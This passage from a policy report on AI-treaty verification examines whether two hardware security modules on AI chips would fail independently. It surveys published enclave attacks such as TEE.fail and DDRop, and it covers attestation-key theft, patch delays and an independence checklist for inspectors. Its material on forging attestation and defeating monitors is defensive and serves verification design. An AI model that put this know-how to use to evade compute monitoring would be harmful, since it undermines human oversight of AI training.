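| AMD's startup and internal data routing | Fabricked, Staleus, Mior | Two SEV-SNP processors | SEV-SNP and TDX |
| Data left inside AMD processors | SKYFALL | Two SEV-SNP processors, for theft of secrets | SEV-SNP and TDX |
| Errors in Intel's TDX firmware | Google and Intel's review; August 2026 advisory | Two TDX processors | TDX and SEV-SNP |
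| Shared reference code | TPM 2.0 flaw | Two TPMs built on that code | A TPM and a module with separately written code |

An Intel–AMD pair avoids most of the software flaws in the table. It does much worse against the physical attacks, which tend to defeat both modules and so raise the covariance in the earlier equation.

Both processors can be "at risk" even if a device that forges one report can't automatically forge the other. DDRop interferes with AMD's SEV-SNP, but its forged attestation depends on details of Intel's TDX. The prover would need to do more work to forge a report on AMD's processor using the same weakness.

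Different flaws can also lead to the same result. DDRop on TDX and Mior on SEV-SNP have unrelated causes and need different equipment. But both stop security data from reaching memory during setup, and both let an attacker turn on a debugging feature and falsify the record of what a virtual machine started with. The two companies' products are similar enough to give attackers similar targets.

Some attacks don't involve the memory link. A team from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google showed in TDXRay that a cloud operator could infer secrets from how a TDX machine uses the processor's shared caches. In its response, *TDXRay* (2026), Intel says developers can prevent this by writing software whose memory use doesn't depend on secrets. AMD says in its own response, also titled *TDXRay* (2026), that the paper reveals no new flaw in AMD's products,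 but it gives developers much the same advice. Two modules with different hardware could therefore leak the same secret if they run the same carelessly written program.

Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, reports another shared weakness, which comes from the way processors guess which instructions they will need next. Intel, AMD and Arm all use this technique for speed. The researchers attacked web browsers and operating systems rather than enclaves, so the finding isn't evidence of forged attestation. It does show that a third processor maker wouldn't necessarily have different weaknesses.

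### Keeping secrets off external memory

TEE.fail, Battering RAM and DDRop all require access to the wires between a processor and its memory. They could not read or change the keys, code and records of a monitor that keeps them all on its own chip. This is difficult for a cloud server, which needs a very large memory, but a guarantee processor that only checks and signs reports could be much smaller. If it did need some external memory, it might also be practical for it to check that the data it reads back is current, which the cloud products do not do.

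The monitor's inputs need protection as well as its secrets. Suppose it checks a training job by reading the AI chip's records from ordinary server memory. A device like DDRop could leave an old record in place, and the monitor would then sign a false account even though its key was safe. To prevent this, the monitor would have to read the data before it reached that memory, or the designers would have to put the memory inside the monitor's sealed casing, as the flexHEG proposal does with the AI chip.

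Other physical attacks would remain. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one that could let an attacker with physical access run code on the security processor in AMD's chip. AMD considered the attack out of scope but fixed it. AMD also summarises an attack called PowerHooK that recovers parts of an encryption key from a processor's power readings. Voltage glitching could defeat a comparator and could also be used against a monitor.

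Even so, this is a good way to choose a second module. An enclave and a small monitor wouldn't share the weakness that the cheapest known cross-vendor attacks exploit, and the prover would have to develop a different physical attack for each one.

### Shared cryptography

Two modules can have separate factories, firmware and memory and still sign their reports with the same algorithm. If an attacker found a practical way to forge its signatures, they could defeat the two-of-two rule without touching either module. They would need only the public keys, which the verifier's register of chips might contain.

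Newer cryptographic methods sometimes fail suddenly. In 2022, the cryptographers Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys that NIST was then considering as a standard. SIKE was meant to resist quantum computers, but their attack recovered the keys of its smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor.

A signature method could fail the way SIKE did, even though SIKE didn't sign messages. Treaty modules might well use ML-DSA, a NIST signature standard that, like SIKE, is meant to resist quantum computers. ML-DSA's security depends on lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in many dimensions.

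The fate of SIKE is a reason not to rely on one method in both modules, though it is no reason to avoid ML-DSA altogether. One module could sign with ML-DSA and the other with SLH-DSA, a NIST standard based on hash functions instead of the mathematics behind ML-DSA. A forger would then have to break both methods. The designers would need to use different methods for the manufacturers' certificates too. They should also check whether the modules use the same hash function to make software fingerprints. If an attacker could create two programs with the same fingerprint, both modules might approve the wrong one even if they were working correctly.

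Using two algorithms requires inspecting more code and sending larger messages, but it is much easier than building a second processor. It also protects against a failure that physical separation would not prevent.

### AI and the cost of a second break

A second module helps most if breaking it takes about as much work as breaking the first. AI tools can weaken this protection by making every search for flaws easier and by using what an attacker learned from the first module to look for related flaws in the second.

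Even the first effect raises the risk proportionally more for a pair than for a single module. In the earlier illustration, each module had a 10% chance of being broken, so an independent pair had a 1% chance. If better tools triple the chance for each module to 30%, the chance for the pair rises ninefold, to 9%. The pair is still safer than a single module, but by a factor of about three instead of ten.

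Some evidence from 2026 suggests that language models are useful for finding these vulnerabilities. Swidowski and colleagues used Google's Gemini in their review of TDX, alongside manual analysis, conventional code-checking programs and live tests. The new version of Intel's firmware had added 34,862 lines of code, and the conventional programs found little. The team said language models had improved significantly since Google's previous review. The review found five vulnerabilities, but they came from the combined effort, so they don't show how much Gemini contributed. The work took place in mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

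The review also did not test whether breaking one module makes a different module easier to break. This seems most likely where the two share code, a specification or a general design. An attacker who found a gap in how one module handles a rule could ask an AI system to look for the same gap in the other. If the designs were unrelated, less of what the attacker learned from the first module would apply to the second.

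Defenders can use the same tools before they install the modules, with source code that an attacker may lack. They gain most if the firmware is small enough to check thoroughly and easy to repair. Software tools help less against a physical weakness, because someone still has to replace the hardware.

### What the published record misses

Published attacks are a biased sample. Researchers study products they can buy, and nobody sells the guarantee processors that a treaty would use. Governments have little reason to publish the attacks they find. Researchers are also more likely to publish a successful attack than a failed attempt to repeat it on another company's product, so published work is a poor guide to how often attacks fail to transfer.

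The record of known attacks partly reflects which chips researchers choose to study. Several of the recent AMD attacks came from ETH Zurich researchers who already knew how AMD routes data inside its chips, so a long list of AMD flaws may partly show that a skilled group kept working on AMD. The Mior team tested only one processor because it couldn't modify the startup firmware on the others.

Intel (2026) advertises that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in its enclave firmware than Intel did from 2023 to 2025. Intel has an interest in this comparison. The figure also counts only reported flaws, so a company that searches harder or discloses more will look worse.

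For these reasons, the share of published attacks that work across vendors can't be used as the probability that one attack would defeat both modules in a treaty. Individual demonstrations are more reliable evidence because they hold regardless of how the researchers chose their targets. For example, a $159 device worked against three enclave products from two competing companies.

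## How have existing systems split trust, and how do they recover from a break?

A two-of-two rule fails when a prover can exploit both modules at once. The risk depends on how often each module breaks and how long it stays broken before somebody notices and fixes or replaces it. The messaging service Signal had to plan for this risk when it designed a system that divides each user's secret among three makes of enclave.

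### Signal's three enclaves

Signal encrypts messages so that only the users' devices can read them. Someone who loses a phone loses the key too, and Signal can't simply store a copy, because it could then read the messages. A short PIN could protect a stored key, but a four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so something has to limit the number of guesses, including those by Signal's own staff.

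Signal's earlier systems enforced the limit with a single type of enclave. Connell, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*, describe a replacement called Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3). It uses three clusters of servers: Intel SGX in Microsoft's Azure cloud, AMD SEV-SNP in Google Cloud, and Nitro in Amazon's cloud, AWS. Backup and recovery work roughly like this:

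1. The phone connects to a server in each cluster and checks its attestation.
2. Each cluster creates a random key for that user. The clusters never communicate with each other.
3. The phone disguises the PIN and sends it to all three clusters. Each one scrambles it with its own key and sends it back, and the phone removes the disguise. The result depends on both the PIN and the cluster's key, but the cluster learns neither the PIN nor the result.
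4. The phone splits the user's secret into three shares and uses the three results to lock them.
5. To recover the secret, a new phone first proves that it belongs to the user, for example with a code sent by text message. The user enters the PIN, and the phone repeats the exchange. Only the right PIN produces results that unlock the shares, and the clusters can't tell whether it was right.

Each cluster counts the requests for each user and deletes its key when the count reaches a fixed limit, even if every guess was correct.

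In the paper's notation, there are *n* = 3 clusters, and the secret is safe as long as an attacker controls no more than *t* = 2 of them. An attacker who controls two clusters still needs an answer from the third for every guess. If the limit is ten guesses, the attacker has a 0.1% chance of finding a random four-digit PIN. An attacker who controls all three can try all 10,000 PINs on an ordinary computer.

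Someone with access to a server's memory could also attack the counters by restoring an old count. In production, each cluster has seven servers in different places, and at least five must agree on every change. Any two groups of five have at least three servers in common, so resetting the count on two servers isn't enough.

Connell and colleagues put the cost of the servers at $0.0025 per user per year, and recovery took 365 milliseconds on average. One reason both figures are so low is that each server stores less than 200 bytes per user. A module that checks AI training has to handle far more data.

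This design makes recovery less available, because nobody can recover a key unless all three clusters are working. If each cluster were down for nine hours a year, at separate times, recovery would be unavailable for 27 hours. Signal accepts this, and writes in its documentation that it would "happily discard every secret in the system" to avoid leaking one. It can accept that loss because phones keep their own copy of the secret and can make a new backup. The loss would affect only people who lose their phones before that happens.

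It is unclear how much of the design is in use today. In July 2024, Connell and colleagues reported that Signal had released an initial version to millions of users and was still deploying the full system. Signal retired an old enclave from SVR2, the predecessor of SVR3, in about February 2025, according to *Releases*, its log of software changes. This suggests that SVR2 was still in service then. By July 2025, Signal was also working on SVR-B, a service for backups.

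Signal's newer message backups also rely on a 64-character recovery key that the user's device generates, according to MacRumors' *Signal Private Messenger Rolls Out Secure Backups for iPhone* (2025). A random key that long is impossible to guess, so it doesn't need an enclave to limit guesses.

SVR3 shows that one organisation can build and run three makes of enclave together at low cost, but it doesn't yet have a long record of surviving breaks.

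### When two of the three share a weakness

SVR3 assumes that an attacker is unlikely to have working attacks on all three enclave types at once. Connell and colleagues argue that companies patch many flaws quickly, so an attack on one type will often stop working before the attacker finds one for another type.

The cross-vendor attacks on memory weaken this argument. TEE.fail and DDRop both affect SGX and SEV-SNP, so an attacker who could use such a method in both clouds would have only Nitro left to defeat. Suppose each type has a 10% chance of being broken. If the breaks are independent, the chance that all three are broken is 0.1%. If SGX and SEV-SNP always break together, that chance is 1%, the same as for two independent modules.

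The secret would still be safe until Nitro was also broken, which justifies Signal's choice of threshold. If any two clusters could recover a secret, the service would be more reliable, but a single weakness shared by Intel and AMD could expose every user's secret.

To attach a device to the memory of both the Intel and AMD servers in SVR3, an attacker would need people inside both Microsoft's and Google's data centres. A treaty would lack this protection because the prover would hold both modules. The seven-server clusters would also help much less if the prover could reach all seven servers.

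A more basic problem is that an attacker can keep the keys it steals. Connell and colleagues count breaks as simultaneous if they fall within the time it takes to learn of a flaw and replace the affected enclaves. But when processors need a security update, SVR3's procedure is to add patched servers, copy the database to them, including users' keys, and then shut down the old ones. An attacker that read the SGX cluster's keys in January could therefore still use them after breaking the next cluster in June. The stolen keys become useless only when the user makes a new backup, because each cluster then creates a new key.

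### How long are two modules broken at once?

Suppose each of two modules is vulnerable for 73 days a year, which is a fifth of the time. If these periods fall independently, both modules are vulnerable for

0.2 × 0.2 × 365 = 14.6 days

or about 15 days a year. With three modules it would be about three days.

These averages are a little misleading. Suppose each module has one continuous 73-day period, starting on a random day. The two periods overlap if they start within 73 days of each other, in either order, which happens in 40% of years. In those years, the overlap averages 36.5 days. If a prover needs only an afternoon to copy two keys, the 40% chance of an overlap matters more than the 15-day average across all years.

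The 73 days must include any time when only the prover knows about the flaw. If the prover finds each flaw 146 days before it becomes public, each module is vulnerable for 219 days, which is three times as long. The time when both are vulnerable becomes nine times as long, or 131 days. The verifier would learn of only part of that period, and only afterwards.

The modules' periods of vulnerability also may not fall at independent times. Intel and AMD both announce many flaws on the second Tuesday of the month, when much of the software industry releases fixes. If they announce two flaws on the same day, even unrelated ones, and the prover takes 73 days to install both fixes, both modules are vulnerable for the whole 73 days.

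Some hardware flaws are never fixed. If module A has one, it stays vulnerable, so the pair is vulnerable whenever module B is.

| What happens | A vulnerable | B vulnerable | Both vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws appear at independent times and get prompt fixes | 73 days | 73 days | 15 days |
| The prover finds each flaw 146 days early | 219 days | 219 days | 131 days |
| The makers announce unrelated flaws on the same day | 73 days | 73 days | 73 days |
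| Nobody can fix A | 365 days | 73 days | 73 days |
| Nobody can fix A, and the prover finds B's flaw 146 days early | 365 days | 219 days | 219 days |

A stolen key has much the same effect as an unfixable flaw. *Does Signal's secure value recovery really work* (2020) describes SGAxe, an attack in which researchers extracted SGX's attestation keys. A patch stops further theft, but the thief still has the keys already taken. If the verifier still accepts those keys, the prover can steal A's key in spring and B's in autumn and forge reports from then on, even if the two modules were never vulnerable at the same time.

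### Keys that stay valid after a patch

A verifier has to stop accepting a stolen key. Intel's process for this is called trusted computing base recovery. When Intel announces a flaw, it publishes signed reference data listing which versions of its firmware are up to date, and issues new certificates for the processors' keys. A verifier that uses the new data can tell when a report came from a processor without the fix.

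However, according to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, verifiers get the new data on the day of the announcement only if they request "early" data. The standard data, which they get by default, changes 12 months later. For the flaws that Intel announced on February 10, 2026, it changes on February 10, 2027. Until then, a verifier using the standard data may accept an unpatched processor as up to date.

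The delay used to be much shorter. In *Act now*, a post for the security company Fortanix, Beekman (2025) explains that the old and new data were once valid together for at most six weeks. Intel extended the overlap to six months for its March 2024 update and to 12 months for its November 2024 update. Until April 2025, a verifier relying only on Intel's signatures couldn't tell which version of the data it had received. Intel now publishes signed version numbers, so a verifier that checks them can reject old data.

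These one-year periods can overlap. Intel's Xeon 6 processors with E-cores (its smaller, more efficient cores) needed security updates in May 2025, August 2025 and February 2026. A verifier using the standard data would accept one of these processors even if it lacked at least one published fix at any time from May 13, 2025 to February 10, 2027, about 21 months. Not all the flaws would let a prover forge a report, but a treaty verifier shouldn't take that chance when it can get the new data immediately.

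The long delay makes sense for cloud companies, which don't want their customers' software to reject thousands of machines overnight. A treaty would need its own deadline, because the prover may have reasons to delay a patch.

Even then, the process works only if the update stops the leak. TEE.fail extracted keys from fully updated machines, which would pass the check.

*Deploying decryption oracles for fun and non-profit* (Gupta, Kaptchuk and Miers, 2026) proposes replacing keys before anyone knows of a break. In its backup system, new servers regularly take over from old ones and generate fresh keys. Treaty modules could similarly generate new attestation keys every month, which would limit the damage from unnoticed thefts. A key stolen in March would be useless in April unless the prover repeated the attack.

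Requiring two modules wouldn't help if the prover had the key that certifies the modules' keys. Gupta and colleagues warn that some backup designs rely on a few keys belonging to enclave makers, and that losing one would be catastrophic. A treaty would have the same weakness unless separate authorities certified the two modules.

### TeeDAO

SVR3 uses a fixed set of clusters, and its operator decides when to replace them. TeeDAO, the system by Xu and colleagues that periodically refreshes its shares, makes removal and replacement part of the design. A committee of servers with different enclaves runs it under agreed rules, so that no single administrator can change the membership:

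1. Enclave makers publish signed lists of the versions they no longer consider safe.
2. The servers compare these lists with each other's attestations. If a server is running an unsafe version, the committee removes it, which requires cryptographic approval from enough members.
3. The remaining servers refresh the shares and redistribute them.
4. The removed server can rejoin once it has a patch and passes attestation again.

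The committee also immediately removes a server that signs contradictory messages, whether or not its maker has announced a flaw.

With 61 servers, the prototype handled up to 1.8 times as many storage requests as COBRA, an earlier system. When computing on shares, it added less than 10% overhead for most tasks, and the 18% figure mentioned earlier applies to heavier ones such as machine learning. These figures measure speed. The security argument depends on two assumptions that recent attacks call into question.

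The DDRop attack works on both SGX and TDX, the two Intel platforms among the prototype's three, contrary to the assumption that each type of enclave takes a different attack to break. The two also share a root certificate. Beekman points out that it covers TDX even though it is called the Intel SGX Root CA. Anyone who stole its private key could create false credentials for both platforms.

TeeDAO tolerates *t* compromised servers out of 3*t* + 1, so a committee of 61 can tolerate 20. But if the 61 servers use only three platforms, at least one platform must have 21 or more, and an attack that compromised every server on that platform would exceed the limit. If the servers were split evenly, an attack on both Intel platforms would compromise about 40 of them.

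With a fourth platform, the committee could run 15 or 16 servers on each and survive the loss of any one platform. But to survive a weakness shared by SGX and TDX, it would have to limit those two to 20 servers combined. A treaty that relied on such a committee should therefore count platforms with a known common weakness as a single platform.

The other assumption is that makers eventually announce the flaws in their products. Intel and AMD treat attacks like TEE.fail as out of scope, so they may never list the affected processors as unsafe. TeeDAO's rules would then leave those processors in the committee.

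TeeDAO's refresh replaces the shares of a secret, which makes previously leaked shares useless, but it can't correct a false report that the verifier has already accepted.

### MVTEE

TeeDAO mostly responds to flaws that someone has already announced. *MVTEE* (Qin and Gu, 2025) tries to detect an attack while it is happening by running several versions of an AI model in separate enclaves and checking whether they agree.

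Before the system goes into service, it cuts the model into sections at partly random places and makes several versions of each section that do the same calculation in different ways. One version might replace a step with an equivalent series of smaller steps, while another might use a different software library or compiler. When a user sends a request, a separate monitor enclave gives the same input to several versions of the first section and compares their outputs. If the outputs agree, the monitor passes the result to the next section. If they disagree, it can take a vote, stop, or swap in other versions.

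MVTEE is designed to guard against flaws in AI software, which are common. Qin and Gu count more than 140 memory-corruption and overflow vulnerabilities in Google's TensorFlow library since 2019. An attack that exploits one of these will often crash or alter only the versions that use TensorFlow. The operator can save computing power by duplicating only the most sensitive sections.

MVTEE gives much less protection against a flaw in the enclaves. The versions differ mostly in software, and a single monitor enclave, the root of trust, oversees them all. An attacker who controls the monitor can make it approve anything. Qin and Gu also leave out side-channel attacks, such as inferring secrets from the way a program uses memory, and assume that MVTEE's own components have no flaws. A treaty could use MVTEE to protect the software inside one module, but it would still need a second, independently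 designed module.

Its pool of ready-made versions is still a useful idea. The maker of a treaty module could prepare several firmware versions and have both sides inspect them in advance. If one proved flawed, the chips could switch to another within hours instead of waiting for a patch and a new review. This would help only if the replacement didn't share the flaw, and the programming experiments described earlier suggest that some versions would.

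### What a treaty would have to decide

Suppose a chip has two modules under a two-of-two rule, and on March 1 a university publishes an attack that extracts module A's key. The treaty needs to have settled three things by then.

The first question is who can declare module A broken. The module's maker is a poor choice, because it may be based in the prover's country or may regard the attack as out of scope. If the verifier can decide alone, it can halt a rival's chips with a false accusation. If both sides must agree, the prover can veto the decision and keep using the stolen key.

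It would be better to agree in advance on what evidence would automatically trigger a response. One trigger could be contradictory signed statements, as in TeeDAO. If a module's key has signed two incompatible reports about the same week, anyone can check the signatures and see that something is wrong. Another trigger could be a demonstration in which the university's researchers repeat the attack on modules chosen at random from the treaty's stock, while both sides watch. This might take a few weeks to arrange, so the treaty could require extra inspections in the meantime.

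Neither trigger covers a flaw that only the prover knows about, so regular key changes are worthwhile even when nothing seems wrong.

The parties must also decide whether to let the chips run on module B alone while module A is out of action. Signal puts security ahead of service, but a treaty can't shut down an AI industry as readily. If the 4 million chips mentioned earlier, worth $120 billion, have a useful life of five years, leaving them idle for 90 days wastes about 5% of that life, or $6 billion.

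The right response to a break could depend on which module broke. In the two-bloc design, the verifier relies on the module its own side built. If bloc A holds the chips and module A breaks, bloc B loses little by accepting reports from module B. But nothing then stops module B from leaking bloc A's models, so bloc A might have to choose between running the chips at that risk and turning them off. If module B breaks instead, bloc B loses its only trustworthy source of reports and has a much stronger case for a shutdown or on-site inspectors.

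For a prover outside both blocs, running on one module raises the chance of a successful forgery from 1% to 10% in the earlier illustration. A time limit on running this way would reduce what the prover could gain. The secret training runs that most worry Baker and colleagues take several months, so a 30-day exemption wouldn't cover a whole run. The treaty should also limit the total number of exempt days each year. Otherwise, a prover could delay repairs or use one exemption after another.

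Finally, the parties need to know how long a replacement would take. According to Intel's guidance, some firmware updates take effect on a running machine, while others need new startup firmware from the server's manufacturer and a complete restart. Signal needs about 90 days to get a new version of its app to all its users, and runs the old and new services side by side until then. The flexHEG proposal suggests an update about every three months, which would allow a similar delay. If a module stays vulnerable for 90 days after each announcement, one announcement a year is enough to exceed the 73 days in the earlier calculation.

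Replacing hardware would be much slower. Opening the secure enclosure wipes the keys inside, so each device would need a new module, a new supervised pairing and a new entry in the register. If 50 teams could each replace 200 modules a day, a million devices would take 100 days. That assumes the replacements already exist, and designing and manufacturing a new security chip could take years. The parties could shorten the wait by stocking a third design that they have both already inspected, but they would have to pay for it even if they never used it.

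How the modules are paired also affects how easily one can be replaced. Connell and colleagues chose a method in which the clusters don't communicate, partly so that Signal could update one without redeploying the others. Treaty modules would sign each other's keys, so changing one module's key means updating the other module. The designers should plan for this from the start, perhaps by giving each module a permanent identity key used only to approve its new attestation keys. The identity key would need the strongest protection, because anyone who stole it could approve keys of their own.

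### A shrinking supply of designs

A replacement also has to come from a different design, and the number of available designs can shrink. In October 2026, Intel announced that it would phase out SGX and concentrate on TDX. The last server processors with SGX, code-named Diamond Rapids, are due in 2027, according to Roach (2026), in *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*. Intel's support for existing SGX machines will end in the early 2030s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

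Intel is moving from SGX to TDX for commercial reasons. Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX*, explains that SGX protects selected pieces of code, so developers have to adapt their programs to it, whereas cloud companies can run existing software on TDX with few changes. Organisations that use SGX to verify a specific program will have to rethink their designs, because a TDX machine also contains an operating system. Under a treaty, both sides would therefore have to trust and inspect more code.

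The announcement affects both systems that combine different enclaves. SVR3 could replace SGX with TDX and still use enclaves from three makers, though it would need new software and a new security analysis. TeeDAO's prototype would have only TDX and Hygon's enclaves unless its developers added another platform.

The designs that remain are also more alike. TDX and SEV-SNP both protect whole virtual machines with large encrypted memories, which is what cloud customers want. If other companies respond to the same demand, treaty parties might have several makers to choose from but few designs that fail in different ways.

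A treaty could easily outlast a commercial product. SGX reached Intel's mainstream servers only about five years before the company announced its end. Intel warns that it may not evaluate new flaws in processors past the end of their servicing life. If the parties chose SGX for one of their modules today, by the mid-2030s the verifier might not know whether a newly published attack worked on it, and nobody would be obliged to fix the flaw. The parties could avoid this by commissioning their own modules and owning the designs, but they would have to keep two separate engineering teams employed for as long as the treaty lasted.

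## How could inspectors judge whether two modules are independent enough?

With fewer commercial designs to choose from, treaty parties would need a way to tell whether two modules that look different would also fail separately. Nobody appears to have published such a test for AI security modules, but treaty inspectors could borrow from the rules that nuclear inspectors, reactor engineers and the US government have used to decide when two protections are different enough.

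### Seals and cameras

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can't stay in every storage room, so they leave devices there, such as cameras and seals that show whether someone has opened a container. Where the material would be hard to check again, they normally use two devices for the same job, which the agency calls dual containment and surveillance.

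The 2001 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* has the clearest definition. Two devices must cover each plausible way of diverting the material, and they must be "functionally independent" and "not subject to a common tampering or failure mode". Its examples are two different types of seal, or seals plus surveillance. A similar device that backs up the first counts only as redundancy. The current edition (IAEA, 2022) still recommends dual measures where checking is difficult but drops this definition, so the older wording is more useful for a treaty.

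Suppose a camera watches a sealed container. If someone cuts the lights, the camera records nothing, but the seal still shows whether anyone opened the container. A second camera would fail in the dark along with the first.

The 2001 glossary also sets out a two-of-two rule. A result is acceptable only if both devices worked properly, both support the operator's declaration and neither shows signs of tampering. Otherwise, inspectors settle the matter by checking the material itself. They don't make an accusation on the basis of the failed result, because a broken seal doesn't prove that material is missing.

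The main benefit of independent devices is fewer repeat measurements. At sites with very large stocks, or material that was hard to reach, measuring everything again was difficult, intrusive and costly. Drayer, Sonnier and colleagues (1990), from Sandia National Laboratories in the US and Britain's Harwell laboratory, argued in *Redundant and independent containment and surveillance systems* that independent devices could often reduce the need for it. Their summary does not estimate the saving, and they leave the inspectorate to decide how much equipment is enough.

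### Reactor controls

Reactor engineers have a similar problem with the digital systems that shut a plant down in an emergency. The IAEA's *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009; I&C means instrumentation and control) explains that a common-cause failure requires several components to contain the same fault or related ones, and some event to trigger it. The failures count as concurrent if there is no time to repair the first before the next occurs.

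Both conditions are easier to meet under a treaty. In a reactor, the trigger might be a chance series of unusual sensor readings, but a prover can search for a trigger and then supply it. And if the prover steals keys, it can break the two modules at different times.

The IAEA report lists seven stages at which faults can enter a system, from the first concept and specification to later modifications and maintenance. It also covers how one system's failure can spread to another through electrical connections, bad data or a shared part. Engineers break the plant's controls down into parts, look for faults that the parts could share, and work out how each fault would affect the plant's response to an accident. Because nobody can prove that software is free of errors, the report treats shared faults as a credible risk, and engineers don't have to show that one exists.

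Regulators also classify the differences between systems. A 1994 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, lists six kinds of diversity: design, equipment, function, people, signals and software. Two systems have signal diversity if, for example, one measures temperature and the other measures pressure.

Two processors built by rivals have only some of the differences on this list. Different people build them, probably with different equipment and software, but both processors read the same data and apply the same rules. An enclave and a power monitor also differ in their function and in the signals they read.

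### Two layers of encryption

The US National Security Agency (NSA) lets government departments protect classified data with commercial products if they use two independent layers of encryption. One layer sits inside the other, so an attacker who breaks the outer layer finds only more encrypted data.

The NSA accepts products from two different manufacturers as independent. One manufacturer can supply both products only if it documents how their cryptographic hardware, code bases, cryptographic libraries and development teams compare. The code bases must be significantly different. The manufacturer must also document what it has done to keep the supply-chain risk no higher than it would be with two manufacturers. The NSA then decides whether the evidence is good enough.

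These are sensible things to compare, but the rule is too lenient for a treaty. It doesn't require the comparison when the two products come from different companies, even though different companies can easily use the same code, as the flaw in the TPM reference code showed. The NSA also specifies the same cipher, AES-256, for protecting data in both layers, so the second layer helps against a badly built product but not against a break in the cipher.

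A treaty should require the comparison for every pair of modules. Inspectors should also test manufacturers' answers where they can, because a manufacturer in the prover's country may have reasons to mislead them.

### A checklist for two security modules

The checklist below draws on all these rules and uses some technical terms. An instruction set is the list of basic commands a processor can carry out. A licensed circuit block is a ready-made part of a chip a designer buys from another company. A compiler is a program that turns source code into machine code.

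| What the modules might share | How it could defeat both | How an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Both teams build in the same omission or weakened standard | Have a third team write its own version from the treaty's text, then run all three on difficult cases |
| Design team | The same people repeat a mistake or plant the same backdoor | Compare lists of staff and contractors, and search both sets of source code for copied passages |
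| Instruction set | Attack code for one module needs little change to run on the other | Examine the firmware |
| Licensed circuit blocks | Both chips contain the same flawed processor core or encryption engine | Read the licence contracts and compare the design files |
| Design software | The program that lays out the chips adds the same weakness to both | Compare each finished layout with its original design, using another company's software |
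| Factory | Staff at one plant alter both chips | Image a random sample of each chip and compare it with the approved layout |
| Random number source | An attacker who can predict the numbers can work out both modules' keys | Examine the circuits and test their raw output, including when they are hot, cold or short of power |
| Cryptographic algorithm and code | A mathematical advance or a bug in one library lets an attacker forge both signatures | List every algorithm, including those for certificates and software fingerprints, and compare the code |
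| Firmware tools | One compiler introduces the same weakness into both | Rebuild the firmware with a second compiler and compare how the two versions behave |
| Power and clock | One well-timed disturbance makes both modules skip a check | Disturb the power and clock signals on test devices while recording both modules |
| Memory | The same device or method lets an attacker read or replay both modules' data | Trace the wires, then feed each module old data to see if it notices |
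| Enclosure | One hole in the casing gives access to both | Cut into test devices and see whether anything still protects the second module |
| Update authority | Whoever holds one signing key can install false firmware on both | Trace who can approve updates, and try to install one on each module using the other's authority |

The last four rows are the easiest to verify, because inspectors can test finished devices in a laboratory. Verifying the first two depends much more on documents and people's honesty. Separate design teams may also provide less independence than they seem to, since programmers who had never met made the same mistakes in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

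A random number generator that only scrambles a counter with a secret key can pass the usual statistical tests, yet anyone who knows the key can predict its output. Inspectors therefore need to see the circuit and its raw output. They also need the design files to find licensed blocks that both modules share, because the same block can look different under a microscope if each company's software lays it out differently.

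A shared compiler can introduce the same flaw into both modules, even when both teams write correct code. For example, each team may add a line that wipes a key from memory after use. The compiler may delete this line because the program never reads that memory again, so the wipe seems to have no effect. Both modules may then leave keys in memory.

Inspectors should follow the IAEA's method of listing every way to cheat and checking that both modules guard against each one, rather than adding up the rows to get a score. Two modules could differ in 12 of the 13 rows and still be useless as a pair if one person can approve updates for both. A shared power supply, however, may be acceptable if each module has its own voltage sensor, built to a different design, that stops the module from signing during a disturbance.

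The table also leaves out the connection between the modules. They need one to sign each other's keys, but an attacker who controls module A could use it to send harmful messages to module B. Inspectors should try this attack on test devices.

Modules can become less independent after approval. If both makers respond to an urgent flaw by adopting the same open-source library, their modules will share code that used to be separate. Inspectors would have to repeat the relevant checks after each update.

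### Applying the checklist to two pairs

The table below compares an Intel–AMD pair with a pair made up of an Intel enclave and a simple, hypothetical power monitor. A rival bloc would design and make the monitor, which would store its keys and code on a single chip.

| Item | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX and a rival bloc's power monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Separate, but for very similar products | Separate, and for different measurements |
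| Design team | Separate companies | Separate blocs |
| Instruction set | Mostly shared, though AMD's security processor uses a different one | The bloc can choose a different one |
| Licensed circuit blocks | Inspectors would need confidential records | Easier to avoid, since a simple chip needs few |
| Design software | Probably some overlap, as a few companies dominate the market | Possible overlap |
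| Factory | Mostly separate: Intel's own plants for Intel, TSMC's for AMD | Separate if the bloc has its own plant |
| Random number source | Separate circuits | Separate circuits |
| Cryptographic algorithm and code | Both sign reports with ECDSA, a method based on elliptic curves | The bloc can choose a different method |
| Firmware tools | Inspectors would need confidential records | The bloc can choose different ones |
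| Power and clock | Separate circuit boards in the prover's building | The monitor needs its own supply |
| Memory | Shared weaknesses | Separate |
| Enclosure | Depends on what the treaty adds | The monitor can have its own |
| Update authority | Separate | Separate |

The Intel–AMD pair does well on independence of people, factories and updates, but it shares the memory weaknesses behind TEE.fail and DDRop. The companies could fix the signature problem by adding a second algorithm, but fixing the memory would take new hardware. Inspectors could reasonably count the pair as two modules against most firmware flaws, but only one against memory attacks.

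Server motherboards don't take both Intel and AMD processors, so the two would normally be in separate servers, and usually only one of them would control a given AI chip. The other would have to monitor the chip's traffic from outside, or its signature would not be evidence of what the chip did.

The enclave and monitor look much more independent. But the IAEA's definition also requires both devices to cover each way of cheating. This pair may fail that requirement because the monitor may not detect the prover swapping a declared training run for a similar secret one. Making the modules more different can leave fewer claims that both can check.

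This pair can also share a weakness that isn't on the checklist. Secret training during the sample recordings can blind a monitor like Kimpson's, so the verifier has to know what the chip was running during them. If the verifier relies on the enclave's report to know this, a prover that can forge the report can defeat both modules, even though they have no parts in common. The verifier therefore needs another way to control the recordings.

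### What a few breaks can reveal

A good result on the checklist means inspectors found no serious shared weakness. It doesn't give the probability that both modules will fail, and the parties couldn't work out that probability from the few breaks they are likely to see.

Suppose that 10% of serious attacks succeed against module B, and that researchers have found four ways to break module A. If the modules fail independently, each of the four has a 10% chance of working on B too. The probability that exactly one does is

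4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.29

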